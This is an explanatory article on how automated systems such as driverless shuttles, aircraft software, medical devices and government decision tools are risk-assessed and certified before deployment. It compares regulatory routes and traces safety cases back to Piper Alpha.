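# Risk Assessment and Certification of Automated Systems Before Deployment: Where Safety Cases Fail

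## What a risk assessment before deployment contains

An automated decision system is a machine or program that makes or guides decisions that have physical or legal effects, with little or no human judgement in each case. Examples include autopilots, driverless buses, pumps that set a patient's insulin dose, and programs that stop welfare payments. Before such a system goes into use, the organisation that built it usually has to carry out a risk assessment to determine how it could harm people and what prevents that harm. In many industries a public authority must then approve the system, and it relies heavily on what the builder has written. Practice varies considerably between industries, but they share much of their vocabulary, which engineers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have used for decades.

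The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and it usually writes the assessment. The operator runs the system, and may be an airline and its pilots, a hospital or a benefits office. An assessor from an outside firm or the developer's own staff examines the developer's work. The regulator is the public authority that can refuse permission to deploy the system. The affected people, such as passengers, pedestrians, patients and claimants, are those the system acts on although they neither built it nor run it.

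### Hazards, risks and operating conditions

The terms are easiest to learn from a small example, here a hypothetical driverless shuttle. It is an electric bus with eight seats that runs three kilometres between a railway station and a hospital, on the same streets all day, at no more than 20 km/h. A supervisor in a control room watches four shuttles on screens and can move or halt any of them.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as "the shuttle does not detect a person in its path". The harm is the collision, and one possible cause of the hazard is a dirty camera lens. Engineers distinguish between the three because one hazard can have a dozen causes and can arise many times before anyone gets hurt, since most pedestrians jump back.

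Risk combines severity, meaning how bad the harm would be, with likelihood, meaning how often to expect it. Suppose that on this route a person steps out close in front of the shuttle once in 500 trips. At 40 trips a day, that happens about 29 times a year, and a shuttle that did nothing would hit someone on most of those occasions. The developer therefore fits emergency braking, and tests suggest that it fails at most once in 1,000 such events. If so, the shuttle would hit someone at most once in 500,000 trips, or roughly once in 34 years. The risk that remains after the developer has taken its measures is called the residual risk. A person or authority has to decide whether it is acceptable, because that cannot be calculated.

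Safety measures can also create new hazards. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, so the developer has to add that hazard to its list and perhaps require everyone to sit. John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) gives the example of an automatic system that puts out fires in an aircraft's cargo hold. Engineers must then ask how that system could itself fail or cause damage.

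All these figures hold only within the operating conditions: the places, speeds, weather, users and data for which the developer assessed the system. If the shuttle runs outside them, perhaps on an icy road or past a school at four o'clock, the estimate of "once in 500 trips" no longer applies. Similarly, if an agency tested a benefits program only on the records of people with one steady employer, a claimant with three casual jobs falls outside its operating conditions, though the screen may not show it.

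### Four documents and their readers

The developer's engineers write the hazard analysis, mainly for themselves and their colleagues in design. They search methodically for hazards, their causes and the measures that control them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), engineers usually identify the hazards, then assess, control and monitor the risk from each, set an acceptable level of risk, and record all of this to support the safety case.

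A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Unlike a hazard analysis, it has a conclusion to support. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* that in Britain's safety-critical industries, manufacturers and operators write the safety case and submit it to the regulator, and independent assessors typically challenge it. Most safety cases are confidential. Feakins and colleagues stress that the developer should start the safety case early in development and keep it up to date until the system leaves service.

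Certification is a formal decision by an authority, or a body it has empowered, that a system meets set requirements. The certificate is issued to the developer, and everyone else relies on it. Rushby describes the purpose of certification as assuring society at large that the system poses no unacceptable risk of harm. A certificate need not rest on a written safety case. For aircraft software, certifiers mostly check the developer's work against a standard. The experts who drafted the standard presumably argued about why its requirements make software safe, but Rushby points out that they generally did not write that argument down.

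Impact assessments are used mainly for administrative systems. The agency that wants to use the system often writes the assessment for its own management, oversight bodies and sometimes the public. It describes how the system may affect people and their rights, such as who might wrongly lose a payment and how that person could contest the decision. The industry and country determine which of the four documents the law requires and when.

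### The severity scale of civil aviation

Aviation has the most explicit rules on how much likelihood goes with how much severity. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration gives to makers of large aeroplanes, each way in which an aircraft system can fail falls into one of five classes. Failures with no effect on safety carry no probability requirement. The other four look like this:

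| Class | Effect of the failure | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
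| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The developer calculates this average by dividing the number of times it expects the failure over the life of all aeroplanes of the type by their total flight hours. Rushby shows how one can arrive at a billion. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten kinds of potentially catastrophic failure apiece, there are 100 kinds of failure. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each kind, about one failure would be expected in the fleet's whole life. The estimate is rough and dated, because recent types run to thousands of aircraft that fly more hours for more years.

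Engineers calculate such small failure rates by multiplying. If a backup part can break unnoticed but is broken no more than a thousandth of the time, and the main part fails once in a million hours, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, which they are not if, for example, a leaking pipe can soak both parts. In this context, the FAA uses "residual risk" in a narrower sense, for the chance of the second failure once the first has happened unnoticed.

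The FAA does not treat the figures as accident-rate targets, and a design that meets 10⁻⁹ on paper does not pass if experience shows that the failure occurs. A single broken part must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the break. The FAA also does not think it feasible to quantify the errors of pilots and mechanics.

### What such a number means for software

Metal parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but software does not wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explain that software faults come from mistakes in design or coding and are present from the first day. A backup computer running the same program has the same faults. Separate teams can write separate versions, but Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming that the versions would fail independently.

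Software can have a meaningful failure rate even though the program doesn't change, because the situations it meets arrive more or less at random. The rate is how often one of those situations triggers a fault, and it is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. The FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is ten times looser, but 10,000 copies would still need about eleven years to produce a single failure, which would be very weak statistical evidence.

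Instead of testing aviation software against a required failure rate, the FAA expects developers to use "development assurance", planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. For software, most of this work follows an industry standard called DO-178C, which has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 69, 62 and 26 for the three levels below. Rushby calls the result a conundrum, since the severity classes come with failure rates while the objectives are all about correctness, and it is unclear why more checking for correctness should justify claiming a lower failure rate.

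Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an answer. On their account the checking buys confidence that the program has no dangerous fault at all. Call that confidence *p*, and let *q* be the chance per flight that a faulty program fails. Then

probability of *n* flights without failure = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the probability that a system is perfect (*p*) is 0.99, and the probability that an imperfect system fails on any given flight (*q*) is one in 10,000, the chance of completing 1,000 flights without failure is about 0.999. Over a hundred million flights, an imperfect system would almost certainly fail, but the chance of no failure never drops below 0.99 because a perfect system never fails. Modest confidence that the system is perfect can therefore support a long-term prediction that no feasible amount of testing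 could.

The second term still matters early on, in case the program does have a fault. Flight tests before approval may amount to only about 1,000 flights, far too few to show that an aircraft type will be safe throughout its life. The three researchers suggest that certifiers in effect approve the first few months of a small fleet's operation, then use its clean record to justify the next few. In-service monitoring, the collection of evidence after release, therefore becomes part of the original argument. They offered this as a theory to test, and one of their open questions was what value certifiers could reasonably assign to *p*, which is a matter of expert judgement.

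No value of *p* rules out a hazard that the specification overlooks. Butler and Finelli say that a program is correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Software that implements the specification flawlessly will therefore repeat the omission every time.

### A safety case for the shuttle

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, sets out the rules. Each claim, or "goal", sits in a rectangle, with the overall claim at the top. Below it are the smaller claims that together are meant to establish it, and the branches end in circles that refer to pieces of evidence. A parallelogram between a claim and its sub-claims explains the reasoning that connects them. Facts about the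 setting go in boxes at the side, and assumptions go in ovals marked with an A. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads point to context and assumptions. The standard forbids loops so that no claim can support itself.

For the shuttle, the developer's tree might read as follows, with each level indented under the one it supports.

- Top claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers between the station and the hospital.
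  - Operating conditions: the fixed route, 6 a.m. to 8 p.m., at most 20 km/h, dry weather or light rain, visibility of 100 metres or more, no ice, all passengers seated, one supervisor for four shuttles.
  - Meaning of "acceptably safe": no more than one collision with injury in 20 years of service, a level the regulator has agreed.
  - Reasoning: every hazard on the developer's list is under control.
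  - Assumption 1: the list contains every credible hazard.
    - Sub-claim: the shuttle stops for people and vehicles in its path. Evidence: 3,000 staged crossings with dummies and no miss; measurements that show a full stop within six metres on a wet road.
    - Sub-claim: if any one part fails, the shuttle comes to a safe stop. Evidence: an analysis that traces each dangerous failure back to its causes; bench tests in which engineers disabled every sensor, brake circuit and computer in turn.
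    - Sub-claim: the shuttle does not drive on when conditions go beyond those listed. Evidence: 400 hours of trials without passengers, in which it halted on all 31 occasions when fog or rain passed the limit.
      - Assumption 2: when a shuttle halts in a bad spot, such as the middle of a junction, the supervisor notices and moves it to the kerb within fifteen seconds.

The earlier figure of "once in 1,000" comes from the 3,000 staged crossings. If braking failed more often than that, 3,000 crossings without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. This is respectable evidence, but only for the kinds of crossing the developer thought to stage.

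The tree lets a sceptical reader see where to challenge the argument, but the Working Group is explicit that drawing an argument in this way does not make it true. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and everything beneath an assumption in the tree depends on it.

Assumption 1 is ordinary, and the standard's own sample uses nearly the same words. Suppose the shuttle correctly stops for a pedestrian at the hospital gate and blocks an ambulance behind it. The detector worked, no part failed, and the weather was fine, so all three sub-claims are true, yet a patient may die. More test crossings with dummies would not have revealed this hazard, because the problem is that the list of hazards omits it.

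Assumption 2 makes the safety argument depend on a person's actions. The FAA allows a similar assumption for pilots, letting the analysis treat an action as done if the pilot can recognise the warning and the task does not overload them. It tells developers to verify both conditions with specialists and, where necessary, in a simulator. The shuttle's developer has verified neither. Fog also halts all four shuttles at once, leaving the supervisor with four junctions to clear in the same fifteen seconds. A careful assessor would require the developer to restate this assumption as a claim and support it with evidence.

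A careful assessor may never see the tree. The people who listed the hazards also chose the tests and wrote the conclusion, and they may also be paying the assessor. Across industries, disputes about safety cases keep returning to whether the hazards are found, who checks, and who is shown the result. The shuttle's supervisor may never learn that the argument depends on those fifteen seconds, and the pedestrians at the hospital gate will probably never hear of the argument at all.

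## How automated systems are approved today

The law where the shuttle runs determines whether anyone outside the company must read its safety case before it carries passengers. In the European Union, an authority would have to approve the driving system first. In the United States, no federal official would have to read the safety case, though some states would require an application. The rules differ just as much between kinds of system. A government agency follows a new aircraft design for years, while the makers of most hiring software sold in Europe will assess their own products.

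### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

Governments regulate vehicle safety in one of two ways. Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, an authority examines a design before sale, and the maker may then sell every vehicle it builds to that design. Under self-certification, the American system, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator looks for failures afterwards. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that type approval therefore depends on the test records and inspections in the file before sale, while self-certification depends on the reports that reach the regulator later.

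On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules meant to serve both systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty and Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 treaty. The two share most of their technical content but differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Countries that apply the UN regulation recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each government decides whether to write it into law. A country that cannot do so is supposed to tell the forum why, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026),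 a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road vehicle regulator.

In December 2026 neither text by itself binds any manufacturer. Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027, because the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to members of the 1958 treaty on 30 July gives them six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect roughly a month after the article was published.

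The manufacturer writes nearly all the documentation. It must describe the operating conditions and, from development until the vehicles leave service, run a safety management system (the company's standing arrangements for finding and controlling risks). Its evidence must combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and it must show that the simulations are credible. All of this goes into a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, calls the draft's "center of gravity". After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and each vehicle carries a recorder for safety data.

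The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' lobby in Washington, outlines the authority's role in its comments on the January draft of the global technical regulation. Officials or their appointed assessors audit the safety management system, then judge the test environments, including the qualifications of the people who run the simulations, and then assess the safety case. Each country can choose whether to run its own confirmatory tests as well. The manufacturer must also arrange an independent review of the safety case, though the draft left open whether the reviewer could be one of its employees.

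The standard is the driving of a "competent and careful human driver", which neither the draft nor its guidance quantifies. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the guidance that asks manufacturers to explain how they interpret and apply the comparison, without presuming any approach to be better than another. A maker of driverless cars will therefore propose its own measure and argue that it has met it, whereas an aircraft maker knows its numerical limits before it starts. The Alliance objects that nobody can certify against a standard without objective measurement criteria, and makes the same complaint about the flat rule that the system "shall not cause collisions". It also thinks the reporting duties are too wide, since an injury that needs "medical attention" could include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy. The Alliance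 has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but it is right that the lack of objective criteria for the human-driver comparison leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case.

The assessors' competence is uncertain. The Alliance asserts that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. In January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities would also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. Britain answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it, according to the official session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One country's assessors may therefore decide for pedestrians in dozens of others. In the autumn, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 lack matching assessment provisions and vice versa, as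 GlobalAutoRegs records. A working group on the second phase of the rules has these faults on its list.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, ahead of the UN. Approval authorities, or the test organisations they appoint, assess the driving system. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, show that its safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, and report data from use to the authorities, according to the regulation's preamble on EUR-Lex. Registrations are capped at 1,500 a year in the Union for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way to lift the cap for automated valet parking, where cars manoeuvre at very low speed in parking areas, and added technical requirements and test scenarios for it. The shuttle would remain under the cap.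 Inside Global Tech expects the EU to build the UN regulation into its own system soon after adoption.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a second step after type approval. The transport secretary must authorise a vehicle as self-driving, after finding that it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and journeys with nobody in charge on board also need a licensed operator. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information or giving false information. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish an annual report.

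Ministers must judge safety against a published statement of safety principles. Under the Act, those principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government consulted on draft principles until September 2026. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, a lawyer's commentary, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements at the approval stage, while authorisation, licensing and in-use regulation remain British. Much of the detail has to come from secondary legislation, so developers cannot yet know exactly which tests and documents they will need.

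### The United States

NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, mirrors and occupant protection in a crash. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. None of the standards covers how well a computer drives, so a robotaxi can meet them all and still drive badly. Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA relies on mandatory crash reports, defect investigations and recalls.

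By law, NHTSA's standards have to be objective and measurable. The Alliance, an industry lobby, argues that a safety case can never meet that requirement because it is a document and an argument. It would accept a separate rule requiring companies to keep a safety case that officials could audit later. It opposes review before deployment and points out that NHTSA lacks both the statutory power and the technical infrastructure for it.

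The exemptions NHTSA granted Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, show what federal approval covers. Zoox had self-certified its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA investigated whether it could do so. Just Auto reported that the agency closed the investigation in 2025 by exempting demonstration vehicles, on condition that Zoox remove or hide any claim that they met all the federal standards. Paid rides needed a further exemption, which NHTSA (2026) granted from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards, ranging from windscreen wipers to crash protection, and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years.

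To win the exemption, Zoox had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. The agency read this test narrowly. It wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver, and that it had no authority to demand better driving when deciding on an exemption. It does compare other things, such as whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), which highlighted the passage.

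The conditions attached to the grant deal more directly with driving. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology matures. According to Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*, which drew on Reuters, Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. The agency can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. The public file contains the owner's manual, a guide for emergency crews, Zoox's answers to the agency's questions and a public version of the confidential appendices.

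Few other companies may have to go through this process. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also has no driver's controls. Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Axios that the ruling helps Tesla to self-certify. NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, and says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished. Two of those changes, including one to the brake standard, were still proposals in July 2026. The agency has also begun work on the first performance standards for automated driving, which Axios estimated would take three years. Its guidance on safety cases and safety management will be voluntary, and comments on what to include are open until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would widen NHTSA's powers.

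States fill some of the space. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, compared nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026 and found three main patterns:

- Georgia and North Carolina ask for registration, insurance and compliance with existing law, with no special programme.
- Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification through an official channel and reports after deployment.
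- California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require permission from an authority before a vehicle operates.

Michigan and Wyoming fit none of these neatly. Wyoming only encourages operators to notify the state in advance. Requirements vary even within the strictest group. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and ties them to the operating conditions. Carrying passengers also requires a permit from a second agency. Texas has had a permit law only since September 2025 and requires much less. Pennsylvania's place in the group is debatable, since Ahsan and colleagues themselves elsewhere describe its model as self-certification with elaborate guidelines.

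### Aircraft

An aircraft maker cannot put a new type into service until an aviation authority has issued a type certificate, the formal finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The authority is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the EU. The maker and the authority first agree on which rules apply and how the maker will show that the design meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. If the design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it and normally publishes them for comment.

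The maker's engineers write the system safety assessment, usually in three stages. First they consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong. If an automatic landing system switches itself off at cruising height with a clear warning, the failure may count as minor because the pilots have plenty of time to take over. If it steers off the runway line in fog, seconds before touchdown and without a warning, the failure is catastrophic. In the second stage the engineers divide the failure probability limit for that severity class among the parts of the proposed design, which tells them how many independent computers or sensors they need and how rigorous the software work must be. In the last stage they use test results and failure data from the finished design to check that the system meets the limit.

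A new large aeroplane must also fly at least 150 hours to show that it works reliably, or 300 if its turbine engines are of a type not used before in a certified aircraft. FAA specialists examine the results, although the agency delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring makers of large aeroplanes to tell the FAA in writing about any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Once the type is in service, the manufacturer must report certain serious failures within 24 hours of establishing that they happened.

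The FAA publishes a data sheet for each type, with its operating limits and the rules it met. The safety assessment itself stays confidential.

### Medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk. Most devices in the middle class reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. FDA staff review the maker's description of the software, risk analysis and test results, and ask for more detail where a fault could kill or seriously injure someone. Many 510(k) submissions contain no clinical trial. New kinds of devices with low or moderate risk take a route called De Novo, and devices in the highest class need full premarket approval, normally with clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

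The FDA has moved closer to the railway and nuclear model for one product, the infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient at a set rate. Since 2014 it has recommended that manufacturers include a safety case in their submissions for these pumps. A significant change to a cleared device can require a new submission, which is a problem for software that learns. Developers can now ask the FDA to authorise a plan in advance that sets out which changes they intend to make and how they will test each one.

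The FDA publishes a summary of the basis for most of its decisions and keeps a public list of devices that use AI, which passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Most of these devices were cleared through 510(k). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, generally within 30 days, and the FDA puts much of that information in a public database.

In the EU, medical device manufacturers generally hire a notified body instead of applying to a government for approval. A notified body is a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. It audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines its technical file, including the risk management records and the clinical evaluation, and issues a certificate for up to five years. Manufacturers can declare conformity themselves for products in the lowest class, but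 the 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class, and software whose errors could cause death in the highest. For devices in the highest class, the manufacturer must also write a summary of safety and clinical performance for the public.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this kind of product regulation to systems that make decisions about people. It classes stand-alone systems as high-risk if they are meant for uses the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, scoring credit, grading students or deciding who gets public benefits. It also classes as high-risk any AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU product law, such as lifts.

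The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The technical documentation must cover the system's purpose, design, data, test results and human oversight, and the provider must keep it for ten years. The Act does not require a safety case, so a provider can have every required document without using them to argue that the system is safe.

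For nearly all the stand-alone systems, the provider then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the technical documentation but do not routinely see it. But providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has recognised as a way to meet the law) or common specifications, which the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise a notified body must examine the system. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's role. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product already needs.

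Organisations that use a system also have duties. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and report the results to the supervisory authority.

These duties were to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for products. In 2026 the EU's legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the European standards bodies had not completed any of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, and several member states had yet to name the authorities that appoint notified bodies. Without a harmonised standard, a developer of hiring software can still assess its own system, though it has to work out alone what "appropriate"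 accuracy or oversight means. A developer of face recognition must use a notified body if there is neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification to apply.

### Government decision systems

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into service. The department fills in this online questionnaire itself. Some questions add points to a risk score, for example if the decisions affect people's liberty or livelihood, if the effects are hard to reverse or if the algorithm is difficult to explain. Others give credit for precautions such as consultation and checks on data quality. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available credit, the tool reduces the risk score by 15 per cent. The resulting score, as a share of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and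 75 per cent.

From Level II upwards, the department needs a review by outside or otherwise qualified experts. From Level III, a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, must approve a Level IV system. A system that scores 55 per cent would be at Level III, but enough good answers about precautions would move it down to Level II, where the computer may decide alone. The staff who want the system give those answers. Departments must publish the completed assessment, but have done so unevenly. Anyone who reads it can at least dispute the score.

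The United States puts similar duties on its federal agencies through memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before use, the agency must test such a system in conditions like those it will meet. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal where appropriate.

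Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and are supposed to stop using systems that do not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work, and has to report the waiver to the budget office. No outside body approves the systems or the waivers. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and a summary of waivers, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the impact assessments.

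### The routes side by side

| Route | Who writes the assessment | Who examines it before use | Required tests | What the authority or the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles, UN rules (not yet in force) | Manufacturer | Approval authority or appointed assessor | Simulation, track and road | Authority: safety case, incident reports |
| Driverless vehicles, Britain (not yet complete) | Company responsible for the driving | Transport secretary, after type approval | Details still to come | Authority: safety information. Public: government's annual report |
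| Driverless vehicles, US | Manufacturer | No federal body; some states | None for the driving at federal level | Authority: crash reports |
| US exemption (Zoox) | Manufacturer | NHTSA, for the waived standards | Evidence of equivalent vehicle safety | Authority: extra reports. Public: part of the application, service maps |
| Aircraft | Manufacturer | Aviation authority, with delegated staff | Laboratory and flight tests | Authority: compliance evidence, failure reports. Public: data sheet |
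| Medical software, US | Manufacturer | FDA | Software tests; clinical evidence for the highest class | Authority: full submission. Public: decision summary |
| Medical software, EU | Manufacturer | Notified body, except lowest class | Software tests, clinical evaluation | Public: safety summary for the highest class |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone systems (from December 2027) | Provider | Provider itself; notified body for some biometrics | Tests against thresholds set beforehand | Authority: documentation on request. Public: database entry in most cases |
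| Canadian federal decisions | Department | Expert reviewers from Level II; senior approval from Level III | Tests for bias and errors in the data | Public: completed questionnaire |
| US federal "high-impact" AI | Agency | Reviewer inside the agency | Tests in realistic conditions | Public: inventory of uses, summary of waivers |

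## The case for safety cases

On nearly all of these routes the developer assesses its own system. Defenders of safety cases accept that, but they want more than test reports. They think the developer should claim outright that the system is safe, give its reasons, and persuade a reader who has the power to say no. The idea comes from industries in which one accident can kill a hundred people, and most of the evidence for it comes from British oil platforms in the early 1990s.

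### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. A second Act, passed in 1965, still governs the licensing of nuclear sites. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), attaches conditions to each licence that require the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to review it periodically.

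Other British workplaces had detailed rules instead. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens concluded that these had multiplied until they did little good. *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* (Allison, 1995), a speech by the then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes one of the committee's examples. Of 270 accidents on 140 construction sites, only 19 per cent could be put down to a breach of the law, so full compliance would have prevented about 50 of them. Parliament responded in 1974 with a law built on general duties, but it did not extend the new approach to oil platforms, where the Department of Energy went on enforcing detailed regulations that owed a good deal to shipping law. The department concentrated on whether structures were sound, since structural failures had caused the worst platform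 accidents in British waters.

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. Of the 226 people on board 165 died, as did two rescuers, according to AIChE's *Piper Alpha Case History*. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted at once. The first was that the operator of every installation should have to submit a safety case to the regulator. (Offshore, the company that runs the platform writes the case, whoever built it.)

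The regulations followed in 1992, and by the end of November 1993 the HSE had received 216 safety cases. Two years later it became illegal to run an installation in British waters unless the HSE had accepted its case. The HSE needed more staff to read the cases. Barrell (1992), who ran its offshore division at the time, records in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in a year, with a target of 400. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union extended the safety case to all its offshore waters (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

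### Why Cullen preferred goals to rules

Cullen thought that detailed regulations fall behind the technology they regulate, leading companies to put compliance ahead of safety and holding back sound innovations. For example, a platform could satisfy a rule requiring two fire pumps of a certain capacity with both pumps in the room most likely to explode, and an inspector would have no grounds under the rule to object.

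When the Commons debated the report, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, argued that platforms differ too much for anyone to write a rule for every situation (Hansard, 1991). Safety aims also conflict. A wall that shields workers from fire, for instance, may also trap leaking gas, and the right compromise depends on the platform. Cullen therefore wanted the law to set the goals and the operator to show how it met them. The regulator would probe the operator's analysis, audit its monitoring and test the results.

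Operators still could not negotiate everything. Barrell stressed that Cullen wanted tough minimum standards. An operator also had to reduce the risk of major accidents as far as was "reasonably practicable", which in British law means until the cost of doing more would be out of proportion to the risk. The operator had to prove that it had done so and could not operate if it failed, whereas under the old rules an inspector had to find a breach.

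### The argument, step by step

Defenders of safety cases argue first that the company that runs a platform or builds a shuttle must stay responsible for its safety, because only that company knows the system in detail and can change it. A company can answer for an accident by showing that it followed the state's rules, but it is responsible for any mistake in an argument it wrote itself. Sujan and colleagues point out that Cullen went further, holding that the safety case should assure the operator first and the regulator second. Barrell likewise saw the work of preparing the case as one of its main justifications, because managers come to understand their own risks by doing it. That benefit is lost if a consultant writes the document and nobody in the company reads it.

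A safety case also sets out assumptions that a list of requirements can leave unstated. For example, the supervisor is supposed to move a stranded shuttle within fifteen seconds. An inspector with a checklist would tick off the control room, the supervisor and the four working screens, but a reader of the safety case can ask where the fifteen-second figure came from.

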